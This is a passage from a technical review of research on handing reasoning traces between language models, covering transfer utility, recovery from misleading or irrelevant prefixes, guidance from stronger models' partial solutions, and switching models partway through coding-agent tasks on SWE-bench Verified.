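GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve models but ranked eleventh on transfer utility. Results like this support the paper's claim that traces from the best-performing models help weak ones least. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third on accuracy and ranked first and third on transfer utility.

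The paper supports the claim with a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order utility, calculated over 36 points, one for each model on each problem set. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the points in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

Much of the −0.39 correlation comes from differences between the problem sets. Most providers scored highest on MATH, where the receivers got less help, and lower on GPQA, where the receivers did better. Calculated from the published scores for each problem set, the correlation is −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on the LSAT. With 12 models, none of these is clearly different from zero. The published confidence interval of −0.42 to −0.36 looks precise because it comes from resampling the traces but not the 12 models.

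The accuracy figures are also questionable. The providers could write at most 8,192 tokens, which puts models that write long traces at a disadvantage. QwQ-32B solved only 40% of MATH, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B solved 89%. On MATH, QwQ-32B's incorrect traces also helped the receivers more than any other model's did, as we would expect if many were unfinished rather than wrong.

It is also unclear which traces counted. The definition of transfer utility includes every correct trace, but the description of the experiment limits the traces to problems that all the providers solved. If every correct trace counted, a weak provider's traces would come mostly from easy problems, which the receivers could also solve more often, so weak providers would seem more helpful than they are.

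So there is little evidence that being accurate makes a model's reasoning less useful to other models. There is clearer evidence that accuracy does not guarantee useful traces. Step scores from a Qwen process reward model were also almost uncorrelated with first-order utility (a correlation of 0.02).

### Length, leakage and the choice of receiver

Longer traces generally helped more. On MATH, GPT-OSS-120B's traces averaged 581 tokens and OpenReasoning-32B's averaged 4,471. The correlation between length and first-order utility was 0.83 on both MATH and GPQA, 0.69 on the LSAT and 0.685 overall.

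Roytburg and colleagues tried to show that utility measures more than length. They fitted a straight line to predict each provider's utility from its length, then subtracted the prediction. What was left had a correlation of 0.729 with the original score, which they took as evidence that length is not the only cause of the ranking.

This check adds almost no information beyond the score's correlation with length. If that correlation is *r*, the score's correlation with what remains after a straight-line fit on length is √(1 − *r*²), exactly for ordinary correlations and approximately for rank correlations. For *r* = 0.685, the formula gives 0.73, which nearly matches the published 0.729. Within MATH and GPQA, where the correlation with length is stronger, the same check gives only 0.41 and 0.44.

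Two individual models provide better evidence that length isn't the only factor. On MATH, QwQ-32B averaged 1,311 tokens and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 1,318, but their first-order utilities were 52.8% and 40.6%. The two have the same number of parameters, and Roytburg and colleagues class both as Qwen-based. The difference in utility probably comes from what they wrote, unless QwQ-32B's correct traces came from easier problems.

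When the leakage check removed prefixes that contained the answer, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH, from second to ninth on GPQA and from first to fourth on the LSAT. The rest of the MATH and LSAT rankings hardly changed. The check slightly disadvantages models that state the answer early, because it leaves mainly their shortest prefixes, but much of Kimi's advantage seems to come from prefixes that contained the answer.

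The choice of receiver made less difference. The rankings from Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B correlated at 0.80 to 0.96 on the three problem sets. Llama-3.3-70B, a far stronger model, gave a ranking similar to Phi-3-Mini's on a sample of 151 MATH problems (correlation 0.92). So some traces are easier for many receivers to continue, which fits a general effect of writing style better than a code shared only within each model family.

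### Possible causes of a family effect

Transfer across model families is common. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) found in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* that one model's reasoning often led other models to the same answer. Bachmann and colleagues thought transfer looked better within a family, but Qwen3-0.6B also gained from GPT-OSS-20B's traces, so a difference in family may weaken transfer but doesn't rule it out.

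Roytburg and colleagues ran a small check that comes closest to a direct test. They replaced Phi-3-Mini with Qwen2.5-14B and measured how much each provider's first-order utility rose. On the 151 MATH problems, it rose by 33.2 points for the four Qwen-based providers and 24.2 points for the other eight. On GPQA, the increases were 17.0 and 13.3 points.

This design compares each provider with itself, so it doesn't favor providers that are generally helpful. But it has only one Qwen receiver, and providers that already scored well with Phi-3-Mini had less room to improve. Repeating the calculation with a non-Qwen receiver of similar strength would show whether the advantage depends on family.

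Researchers have suggested several reasons why model family might matter, including unequal ability, tokenization, shared training data, distillation, reasoning format and skipped steps. Existing experiments isolate only the effect of ability, and only for complete traces.

Khalafyan's study varies model size while keeping the tokenizer and training recipe fixed, and accuracy still ranges from 14% to 59%. Differences in ability this large can easily be mistaken for a family effect when one family has better models than the other, as in *CoT-X*.

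**Tokenization.** Khalafyan's results also show that transfer can fail badly even when both models use the same tokenizer. They don't rule out harm from different tokenizers, but the effect is probably small because the receiver splits the text into its own tokens.

The contrary evidence comes from training. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities a teacher model gives to the words in them. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), a Qwen-based teacher improved a GLM model on two benchmarks but improved a Gemma model, whose tokenizer is less like Qwen's, on only one. However, the two students differ in many other ways, and learning from a teacher's probabilities is quite different from reading its text.

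**Shared training data.** Models from one developer were probably trained on much of the same text, so they may have learned the same facts and tend to use the same methods. A receiver would then be more likely to be able to finish what the provider started. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models on different data, which none of these studies did. Developers also rarely publish enough about their data for outsiders to estimate the overlap.

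Distillation, or training a model on another model's traces, may make it better at continuing similar traces. R1-Distill-Llama-8B would be a good test case because DeepSeek made it by training Llama-3.1-8B on R1's traces. An experimenter could give both Llama models prefixes from R1 and from an unrelated provider's model. The distilled model would probably do better on both sets because it is better at reasoning, but if distillation also helps with continuation, its advantage should be larger on R1's prefixes.

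Training a model to write like R1 does not seem to make its traces as useful as R1's. On MATH, DeepSeek-R1 had a first-order utility of 54.9%, compared with 40.6% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

**Reasoning format.** Models differ in how they lay out calculations, mark corrections and signal that they have finished. In *CoT-X*, rewriting traces helped most when the provider and receiver came from different families or when the receiver was small. Unfamiliar formatting in the original traces could partly explain this, but the rewriting also changed their content. In addition, a Qwen model did the rewriting, which may have made the traces more familiar to Qwen receivers.

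*CompassOPD* (2026) offers indirect evidence that format is not the whole explanation. In its training experiment, a Qwen3-4B student kept improving with a Qwen3 teacher but soon stopped improving with a Qwen3.5 teacher, even though the student had first trained on the Qwen3.5 teacher's traces to reduce differences in style. The Qwen team made all three models, so this "cross-family" gap is between two generations of one developer's models.

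To isolate the effect of format, an experimenter could have a third model reword each prefix without adding or removing steps. If the gap between same-family and cross-family pairs then disappeared, format would be the likely cause.

A weak receiver may struggle to continue a chain of thought that skips steps. In the problem about number bases from the previous section, *b* + 7 has to divide 9*b* + 7. One provider might write that 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56 and conclude that *b* + 7 divides 56. Another might write only the conclusion. A strong receiver can fill in the missing line, but a weak one may start again because it can't work out where the 56 came from. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that strong models could use compact traces almost fully and weaker ones only partly, although it did not isolate compactness as the cause.

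The steps missing from GPT-OSS-120B's prefixes could explain its low transfer utility, regardless of family. If one developer trains its models to be brief and another doesn't, the result could also look like a family effect. The direct test would be to write out the missing steps and give both versions of the prefixes to the same receivers. As a control, some prefixes should get the same number of extra words but no new steps, since longer traces may help for other reasons.

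## When the inherited reasoning is misleading, or correct but too hard

A receiver may inherit reasoning that has gone wrong, or reasoning that is right but depends on ideas it could not have found alone. Average accuracy after a handover doesn't separate these cases. Li and Goyal (ICLR 2026) built a test for each. Recoverability is how often a model that normally solves a problem still solves it after an experimenter inserts misleading reasoning into its trace. Guidability is how often a model that normally fails a problem solves it when given the start of a stronger model's reasoning.

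The mathematics test covered 15 open reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the programming test covered 14 of the same models. Both tests used prefilling.

### Reasoning about the wrong question

The recoverability test has four steps:

1. A model solves a problem correctly, and the experimenters keep its trace.
2. They cut the trace at the very start or after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length.
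3. They add the words "Wait. Let me think" and then a distractor, which is the first fifth of the same model's reasoning about a different problem.
4. The model continues from there and has to answer the original problem.

A model that continues the distractor will solve the wrong problem, so nobody has to check whether the inserted text is misleading. The main scores come from 200 problems that each of the 15 models had solved in all eight attempts, so each model should score close to 100% without a distractor.

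When they inherited misleading reasoning, the models averaged 74.9% on mathematics and 59.1% on programming. AM-Thinking-32B had the best benchmark average in mathematics (82.6%) but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, which is about one-twentieth the size and had a benchmark average of 59.9%, recovered 98.4% of the time.

Li and Goyal write that stronger models are often more fragile. The rank correlation between benchmark score and recoverability, calculated from their tables, is −0.21 in mathematics and about −0.4 in programming. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. It is safer to conclude that benchmark scores don't predict recoverability.

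Because the distractor is about another problem, the test mostly measures resistance to irrelevant text. A real provider would be working on the right problem and might make a plausible mistake. Li and Goyal repeated the mathematics test with distractors written by five other models, and the average hardly changed (74.4%), but those distractors were also off topic.

Distractor length had a modest effect. Li and Goyal doubled it on a second set of problems, chosen separately for each model, and average recovery fell from 51.4% to 47.5% over the four insertion points they tested with both lengths. Scores on this set are generally lower because it includes problems the models solve only some of the time.

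### Why the start of the trace matters

Distractors did the most damage at the very start. These are the averages over the 15 models in mathematics, in percent, with a second version of the test in which Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original trace:

| Insertion point | Original test | First paragraph kept |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.9 | 84.5 |
| 20% | 76.7 | 87.4 |
| 40% | 80.0 | 89.2 |
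| 60% | 80.6 | 91.0 |
| 80% | 81.1 | 78.7 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B recovered 21% of the time when the distractor came at the start of the reasoning, and 70.5% of the time when it came at the 20% point. Reasoning models tend to open by restating the problem and rarely make much progress in those first lines. Li and Goyal suggest that the restatement anchors the rest of the reasoning. When the distractor comes first, the original question is still in the user's message, but the model's thinking mentions only the other problem. Keeping the first paragraph raised the 21% recovery rate by almost 29 percentage points, which fits this explanation.

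The other rows are harder to explain. Keeping the first paragraph should have made no difference at the later points, because the trace already contained it. But recovery rose by 9 to 11 points at the three middle positions, while at the 80% point 11 of the 15 models did worse, and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 29.5 points. Something else probably differed between the two versions, so the true benefit of the first paragraph could be smaller or larger than 29 points. Li and Goyal also write that all but two models averaged more than 83.5% in the second version, but QwQ-32B averaged 79.0%, slightly less than before.

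### Plausible mistakes

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, came closer to the kind of error a provider might make. They cut correct traces from nine open reasoning models at five points and had a different model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, add one wrong step. The original model then continued eight times. They counted a problem as recovered if at least five of the eight answers were right.

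Most models recovered almost every time, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. A harder version gave the models up to five wrong steps, one after another, and let them do some reasoning of their own after each. The two strongest models still got more than 99% right.

Both studies tested several of the same models, so the difference between these results and Li and Goyal's must come largely from the tests. A single wrong step is much shorter than a fifth of a trace. The majority vote also raises scores, since a model that succeeds on 80% of its runs would pass it 94% of the time. Li and Goyal's main scores are all consistent with one run per problem.

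Some of the wrong steps may also not have been wrong. In one example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. If the original is *n*, then

500 + *n* = 9*n* − 12

and *n* is 64. The "wrong" step that von Recum and colleagues print for this problem describes exactly this equation in words, so it contains no error. If many of the inserted steps were like this, the models had little to recover from. But the models also did well with invented mathematical facts. For the same problem, one of these was that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with a 5 in front, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rejected it immediately.

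A smaller experiment in the same paper is a true handover of damaged reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues disturbed traces at the 30% point and then had either the original model or a different one continue. The table gives the percentage of problems recovered:

| Model that continues | Trace by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Trace by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Trace by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
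| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

The diagonal cells are controls in which a model continues its own reasoning. Changing the receiver moved the score by around 30 points, while changing the provider moved it by at most 3, so continuing another model's reasoning did almost no harm here. However, all the models could solve these problems alone, so a receiver could succeed by ignoring the prefix.

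Longer, genuine mistakes can do much more damage. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) collected rare failures of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 2,147 problems that it solved on at least 121 of 128 attempts. They cut each failed trace at nine points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and picked the prefix from which the model's success rate was closest to 50%. Starting from part of a failed attempt could lower the model's success rate to roughly 50% on a problem it almost always solved. This is not an average over all failures, because they chose the prefixes for this effect. The model was also continuing its own mistakes, not another model's.

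A plausible mistake is hard to notice if every equation is true. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), only 32.9% of failed traces contained a false equation that a checker could locate. In the other 67.1%, every equation was true. One such trace multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem did not call for, and made no arithmetic errors after that. A receiver that checked only the calculations would find nothing to correct. To find the mistake, it would have to check whether the multiplication made sense given the question.

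Models also differ in how they respond to errors they could notice. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), models had to complete erroneous partial solutions to mathematics problems. Some openly corrected the error, while others continued despite the contradiction. One model's output began with a promise to correct any mistakes but never identified the error.

Roytburg and colleagues gave two weak receivers wrong traces from 12 other models, the providers. They expected wrong traces to do the most harm when they came from the providers whose correct traces helped most, because the receivers would copy the wrong answers. Instead, the receivers answered correctly more often with wrong traces from those providers than with wrong traces from the others. This suggests that the receivers did not just copy the answers they were given, but some of the wrong traces were probably unfinished rather than misleading.

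No one seems to have run the most relevant test, which would give a receiver long prefixes from another model's failed attempts at problems the receiver can solve. Prefixes from the receiver's own failed attempts could serve as the control.

### Correct reasoning on problems that are too hard

To test guidability, Li and Goyal selected problems that a model had solved in at most one of eight attempts. They took correct traces from three stronger models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B, placed the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% at the start of the weaker model's thinking, and let it continue freely. The five best mathematics models failed too few problems to be included, which left ten models.

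The scores ranged from 3.0% to 9.2% on the problems that all ten models had failed, and from 19.7% to 35.0% on each model's own set of failed problems. The individual sets are easier because a larger model may easily solve a problem that a 1.5-billion-parameter model fails, while the shared set contains only problems that models with 32 billion parameters also fail.

The 9.2% is an average over the four prefix lengths, so it isn't quite a ceiling. With 80% of the guide's trace, the best model solved 14.2% of the shared problems. Here are the averages over the ten models, in percent:

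| Share of the guide's trace | Shared problems solved | Individual problems solved | Individual prefixes containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.9 | 15.0 | 6.1 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 22.6 | 12.5 |
| 60% | 7.6 | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 38.9 | 33.3 |

On the individual sets, 18.6% of the prefixes already contained the correct answer. Models sometimes failed even when given these prefixes. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 43.0% of its problems from the longest prefixes, although 46.2% of those prefixes contained the answer. Li and Goyal report that models can reject a correct answer and switch to a wrong approach.

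The same table also gives some evidence that short prefixes help. Even if the models solved every problem whose prefix contained the answer, that would explain only 6.1 of the 15.0 points at the 20% cut, so at least 8.9 points came from prefixes without the answer. Some of those points are probably luck, because a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts can do so again. Li and Goyal do not report new attempts without a prefix, which would show how many.

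The low scores don't seem to come from confusion over another model's style. Given similar prefixes for problems they always solved alone, the models still solved 98.1% to 99.7% of them. Lu and colleagues found losses from early prefixes with Llama-3.1-8B, but they quoted the prefixes to an ordinary chat model and included problems it could not reliably solve.

Qwen3-1.7B did not benefit from a guide in its own family either. It scored 25.6% with prefixes from Qwen3-235B, one of the models its developers distilled it from, and 33.4% with prefixes from DeepSeek-R1. But eight of the ten models did worst with Qwen3-235B, and each guide's prefixes were for a different set of problems, so this comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of model family.

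Scores on programming were much higher, at 20.9% to 47.3% on the shared problems and 36.2% to 56.4% on the individual ones. Li and Goyal attribute most of this to information already in the prefix. To test this, they also forced an answer straight after each prefix. These are the averages for the seven models on their individual sets:

| Share of the guide's trace | Free continuation (%) | Forced answer (%) |
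|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.5 | 16.0 |
| 40% | 39.6 | 29.7 |
| 60% | 54.2 | 48.2 |
| 80% | 69.5 | 68.7 |

Further reasoning added almost nothing when the models had most of the trace, but it added 6 to 10 points with shorter prefixes. At the 20% cut, it raised OpenThinker3-1.5B from 10.4% to 29.4%. Li and Goyal conclude that the models cannot genuinely continue the reasoning, because forced answers did at least as well as further reasoning for most models at the longer cuts. Their figures show this for only three of the seven models, and only at the 80% cut. A forced program can also include some of the model's own work, so a correct one doesn't prove that the prefix contained the whole solution.

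### Why other studies found that early prefixes help

Bachmann and colleagues found that 20% of a stronger model's trace clearly improved weak models, and Cheng and colleagues found many successes before the answer appeared. These results seem to contradict Li and Goyal's, but the three studies measured different things:

| | Li and Goyal | Bachmann and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
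| Problems | Solved at most once in eight attempts | AIME, whether or not the receiver could solve them | AIME; the 494 cases failed one vote without a prefix |
| Receivers | Ten reasoning models, 1.5B to 32B | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | Four reasoning models, 0.6B to 8B |
| Inherited text | Thinking traces | Thinking traces for Qwen3, finished solutions for Qwen2.5 | Thinking traces |
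| Score | Average over four prefix lengths | Accuracy at each length | First success over a series of prefixes |
| Answer leakage | Counted but left in | Not separated out | Excluded from the 494 cases |

The choice of problems probably matters most. Suppose a receiver always solves 40 out of 100 problems, solves another 40 half the time and never solves the last 20, so its average accuracy is 60%. If a short prefix raises its success rate from 50% to 80% on the middle group and from 0% to 3% on the hardest, its average accuracy rises to nearly 73%. A guidability test would consist almost entirely of problems from the last group, so the score would be about 3%.

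Cheng and colleagues also selected problems that a receiver had failed, but less strictly than Li and Goyal. If a receiver solves a problem on 40% of its attempts, it will fail 68% of votes that need three correct answers out of five, and the problem could then enter Cheng and colleagues' analysis. The same problem would pass Li and Goyal's selection only 11% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also counted the first success over several prefixes, which gives the receiver more than one chance, while Li and Goyal averaged the results from all four lengths.

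Prefix length has a different effect on very hard problems. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on reasoning traces had failed to solve in 512 attempts. They kept sampling until they had one correct trace for each problem, then tested how well the model could continue from prefixes of it. On the five problems they plotted, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix reached a key step, then jumped. In one case, that step was a lemma of Erdős.

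Most of these traces were the model's own rare successes, so a mismatch between two models cannot explain why short prefixes failed. The model needed the key step, and a prefix fixed at 20% of the trace can easily end before that step, especially in a raw thinking trace.

Qwen3-0.6B solved only 15.6% of AIME problems alone in Cheng and colleagues' tests, so most of the set should count as too hard for it. Yet Bachmann and colleagues found that the model improved quickly with raw thinking traces, including those from GPT-OSS-20B. The gains may have come mainly from a few problems that it sometimes solved alone, or short prefixes may help more on hard problems than Li and Goyal's scores suggest. A test of these explanations would run Qwen3-0.6B on problems it fails, remove the prefixes that contain the answer, and compare the results with an equal number of attempts from scratch.

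It is also unclear why guidance works so much better in programming than in mathematics. The programming problems may need fewer difficult ideas, or a partly written program may be easier to finish than a partly written proof or calculation.

### What training changes

The 15 models differ in so many ways that their scores can't show what makes a model recover well. Li and Goyal therefore trained their own models on mathematics, changing one factor at a time.

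They first distilled Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters from three teachers: AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. Every training trace was correct. The students reached similar benchmark and guidability scores, but those taught by AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often, as their teacher had. The difference was statistically significant after 300 training steps, and it also appeared in students with 7 billion parameters.

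Since the traces had no wrong answers, Li and Goyal conclude that the weakness lies in the reasoning style. Von Recum and colleagues offer some indirect support. In their undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, with phrases such as "let me check". When another model paraphrased the start of a trace, it removed much of this doubt. The original model then continued in the same confident style, with doubt in under 8% of sentences, and lost accuracy more consistently than after any other change. A teacher that rarely expresses doubt might pass on the same habit, but Li and Goyal did not measure doubt in AM-Thinking-32B's traces.

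Prompting a model to doubt its reasoning can help it recover from irrelevant text. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted the opening of an unrelated chain of thought 10% of the way through a model's reasoning. Adding "Wait" after the inserted text raised recovery by 20.5 points. Adding it after a wrong step raised recovery by less than 1 point, but the models already recovered well from those steps, so they had less room to improve.

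Reinforcement learning had a larger effect than more distillation. The model attempts each problem several times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Li and Goyal applied it to the two students of AM-Thinking-32B once further distillation had stopped helping. Recoverability rose by 15.3 to 28.9 points, which closed the gap with the other teachers' students. Benchmark scores rose by 5.4 to 7.6 points and guidability by 8.3 to 8.7.

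Li and Goyal suggest that distillation exposes a model only to successful reasoning, while reinforcement learning also exposes it to its own failures and rewards it for recovering from them. They did not test this explanation. Reinforcement learning also does not guarantee good recovery, since AM-Thinking-32B was trained with it too.

Small, carefully chosen training sets gave erratic results. LIMO-32B, trained on only 817 examples, had the lowest mathematics recoverability of all 15 models (29.3%). Li and Goyal trained 3-billion-parameter models on about 600 or 800 selected examples and compared them with models trained on 8,000 or more. The small sets did not always lead to poor recovery, but recoverability varied widely between versions of the same model saved at different points in training, even when their benchmark scores were similar. It varied little with the large sets. LIMO-32B's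 low score may therefore depend partly on which version its developers released.

Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the model on misleading prefixes, starting each new attempt partway through one of the failed attempts described above. Average accuracy without a prefix rose from 40.6% to 44.5% across five mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems reached only 40.7%, because the model almost always solved them and had little left to learn.

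The trained model also recovered better from misleading prefixes. But correct prefixes helped it slightly less than they helped the models without this training, because it had become more likely to depart from the reasoning it was given. Training a receiver to distrust its prefix could therefore make it safer with a poor provider but worse with a good one. In Li and Goyal's experiment, however, recovery from misleading prefixes and use of correct ones improved together.

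Training on correct prefixes can help models learn to solve problems that were too hard for them. Amani et al. (2026), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, trained models with partial solutions, and the models learned to solve mathematics problems that reinforcement learning alone did not teach them. Setlur and colleagues trained their Llama model to continue from the first 40% to 80% of correct solutions, mixed with the original problems. When tested without a prefix, its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. Prefixes from Qwen3-4B, which belongs to a different model family, worked about as well as the model's own.

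The Llama model learned to do more than follow its prefixes. For one problem, more than half the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used the theorem in about 90% of its continuations. As training went on, it used the theorem less and turned to a method that had appeared in under 2% of its early attempts.

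## Switching models in the middle of a coding task

In most of the handovers so far, the receiving model could only write text. A coding agent is a model that also runs commands and edits files, often over dozens of steps, and several coding tools let the user switch models partway through. Someone might start with a cheap model and switch to a better one when it gets stuck, or use an expensive model to find the bug and a cheap one for the rest of the task.

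### What an agent leaves behind

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a message, usually with a tool call, such as a command to search the code or run a test. Software runs the command and adds the output to the text, and the model writes its next message. The full record of messages, tool calls and results is called the agent's trajectory.

A chain of thought consists entirely of the model's own words, so any statement in it may be wrong. But much of a coding trajectory is output from the computer. The error message from a failed test is good evidence no matter which model ran the test, although the model's explanation of the failure may be mistaken.

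A coding agent leaves edited files as well as a trajectory, so an experimenter can pass on its work without the reasoning behind it. Suppose an agent is repairing a program that misreads dates. It opens a file, runs a test that fails, decides that the time zone is at fault and changes line 40. If the experimenter deletes the trajectory, the model that takes over still gets the new line 40, but not the failed test or the reason for the change.

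### Two pairs of models, in both directions

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of switching models during a coding task. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from 12 open-source Python projects (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). A set of tests determines whether the final code solves each issue.

Each pair had a cheap, weaker model and an expensive, stronger one from the same developer: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The files always stayed as the provider had left them. The receiver also got one of the following:

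- **Full transfer:** the whole trajectory, with no sign that another model had written it.
- **Provider's summary:** a summary by the outgoing model.
- **Receiver's summary:** a summary that the incoming model wrote after reading the whole trajectory.
- **Files only:** the original task and a note that a previous agent had worked on it.

With two directions and seven switch points, this made 56 kinds of handover per pair. Ganz and colleagues ran 58,000 attempts, including the solo runs.

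Most of the switches came in the middle of a task or later. They fell between the 5th and 50th percentiles of the provider's run lengths. By the 5th percentile, the shortest 5% of runs have ended, and the others may be well advanced. On average, Haiku had taken about 47 of its usual 80 steps when Opus took over, and Luna had taken about 10 of 14.

### Quality recovery

Ganz and colleagues define quality recovery as the share of the gap between the two models that a handover closes:

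quality recovery = 100 × (*H* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*)

where *W* is the weaker model's pass rate alone, *S* is the stronger model's and *H* is the pass rate after the handover. A value of 0 means the handover did no better than the weaker model, and 100 means it did as well as the stronger one.

When Opus received Haiku's full trajectory, it solved 69.2% of the tasks. Haiku alone solved 60.7% and Opus alone 79.2%, so the switch recovered 8.5 of the 18.5 points between them, a quality recovery of about 46%. The published figure is 47% because Ganz and colleagues calculated quality recovery at each switch point and averaged the seven results.

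These are the results for switches from the weaker model to the stronger one, with the average cost per task in dollars:

| What the receiver got | Claude: solved | Recovery | Cost | GPT: solved | Recovery | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | 69.2% | 47% | 1.61 | 67.5% | 36% | 0.36 |
| Provider's summary | 71.8% | 60% | 0.75 | 68.8% | 40% | 0.27 |
| Receiver's summary | 69.6% | 49% | 0.98 | 68.8% | 40% | 0.43 |
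| Files only | 72.4% | 64% | 0.81 | 79.7% | 84% | 0.50 |
| *Stronger model alone* | 79.2% | 100% | 0.72 | 83.7% | 100% | 0.47 |

And these are for switches from the stronger model to the weaker one:

| What the receiver got | Claude: solved | Recovery | Cost | GPT: solved | Recovery | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | 65.6% | 50% | 0.51 | 81.0% | 79% | 0.41 |
| Provider's summary | 66.8% | 56% | 0.52 | 79.8% | 72% | 0.43 |
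| Receiver's summary | 63.7% | 42% | 0.53 | 80.4% | 75% | 0.42 |
| Files only | 60.9% | 28% | 0.59 | 75.4% | 53% | 0.43 |
| *Stronger model alone* | 75.8% | 100% | 0.85 | 85.8% | 100% | 0.47 |

The solo scores differ between the tables because each comparison includes only tasks on which the provider was still working at the switch point.

Transferring only the files gave the best recovery when switching from a weak model to a strong one, and the worst when switching from strong to weak. Ganz and colleagues checked this by resampling the tasks 10,000 times. For the stronger receivers, recovery with only the files was higher than with full transfer by 3.1 points for Claude (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.0) and 12.2 points for GPT (9.2 to 15.4). For the weaker receivers, it was lower by 4.7 points for Claude (2.1 to 7.3) and 5.6 points for GPT, and both intervals exclude zero.

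The ranking is less certain where scores are close. When Opus took over from Haiku, giving it only the files beat giving it the provider's summary by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

The GPT pair's high recovery when switching from the strong model to the weak one is partly due to timing. Sol had taken about 12 of its usual 18 steps before Luna took over, while Opus had taken only about 15 of 35 before Haiku took over. Luna therefore had less left to do, which would also explain why the switch saved so little money.

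### Was the hidden reasoning passed on?

Anthropic and OpenAI do not show users their models' full chains of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, explains that users get at most a summary and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to send back with later requests. OpenAI has a similar system. A receiving model may therefore be able to use reasoning that the experimenters cannot read.

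Ganz and colleagues write that full transfer kept the provider's reasoning word for word, but they do not say whether, in the coding tests, this included the encrypted part. It probably did for the GPT pair, because OpenAI allows Luna and Sol to reuse each other's reasoning, and Ganz and colleagues explicitly passed on the reasoning items when they tested the same pair on web searches.

The Claude models may have had no hidden reasoning to pass on. Anthropic says thinking is off by default for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and Ganz and colleagues do not mention turning it on. If it was off, the only reasoning in the trajectories was what the models wrote openly between commands. Each model could have read the other's hidden reasoning if thinking was on, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*.

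Switching between other pairs of models would lose the hidden reasoning. OpenAI leaves it out even when a user switches between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Among newer Claude models, Opus 5.5 cannot read Fable 5.1's reasoning, and Anthropic's software drops it without an error. So a user who sends the whole conversation to a new model may be passing on less than they think.

### Why the direction matters

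The pattern is easier to see if we arrange the pass rates by how much the receiver inherited. "Nothing" is the receiver's solo score:

| Receiver | Nothing | Files only | Files and full trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, after Haiku | 79.2% | 72.4% | 69.2% |
| Sol, after Luna | 83.7% | 79.7% | 67.5% |
| Haiku, after Opus | 54.6% | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| Luna, after Sol | 63.6% | 75.4% | 81.0% |

In every row, inheriting more moves the receiver's score closer to the provider's, which helps a weak receiver and hurts a strong one. The edited files alone lowered Opus's score by almost 7 points, more than the trajectory did, while most of Sol's loss came from the trajectory.

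A likely reason is that a receiver without the trajectory has to work out the problem again, so the result depends more on its own ability. Step counts for the GPT pair support this. Sol took about 7 steps after a full transfer and 15 with files only, compared with 17 when working alone (the first two figures are the published totals minus the provider's steps). Sol seems to have mostly finished Luna's work when it had the trajectory, but it did nearly a full run of its own when it had only the files.

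Luna took about 4 steps after receiving Sol's full trajectory and 12 after receiving only the files, close to the 13 or so it takes alone. With only the files, it was redoing work that Sol had already done better.

Step counts explain the Claude pair's results less well. Haiku also took many more steps without Opus's trajectory, but Opus took about 27 steps with or without Haiku's, so any harm from Haiku's trajectory did not come from Opus stopping early.

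Ganz and colleagues also analyze the receivers' computations, but only to explain the costs. Compared with the provider's summary, full transfer made each step by the stronger receiver cost 2.2 times as much with Claude and 1.6 times as much with GPT, while the number of steps was similar. When weaker receivers were given only the files, each step cost about the same, but they took 1.6 times as many steps with Claude and 2.0 times as many with GPT. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's wrong turns may anchor a strong receiver, but the cost analysis does not test this.

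Length is another possible explanation, since Haiku's trajectories were about three times as long as Opus's at the switch, and a long history might distract any model. But Luna and Sol had taken similar numbers of steps at the switch, and removing the weaker model's trajectory helped most for that pair.

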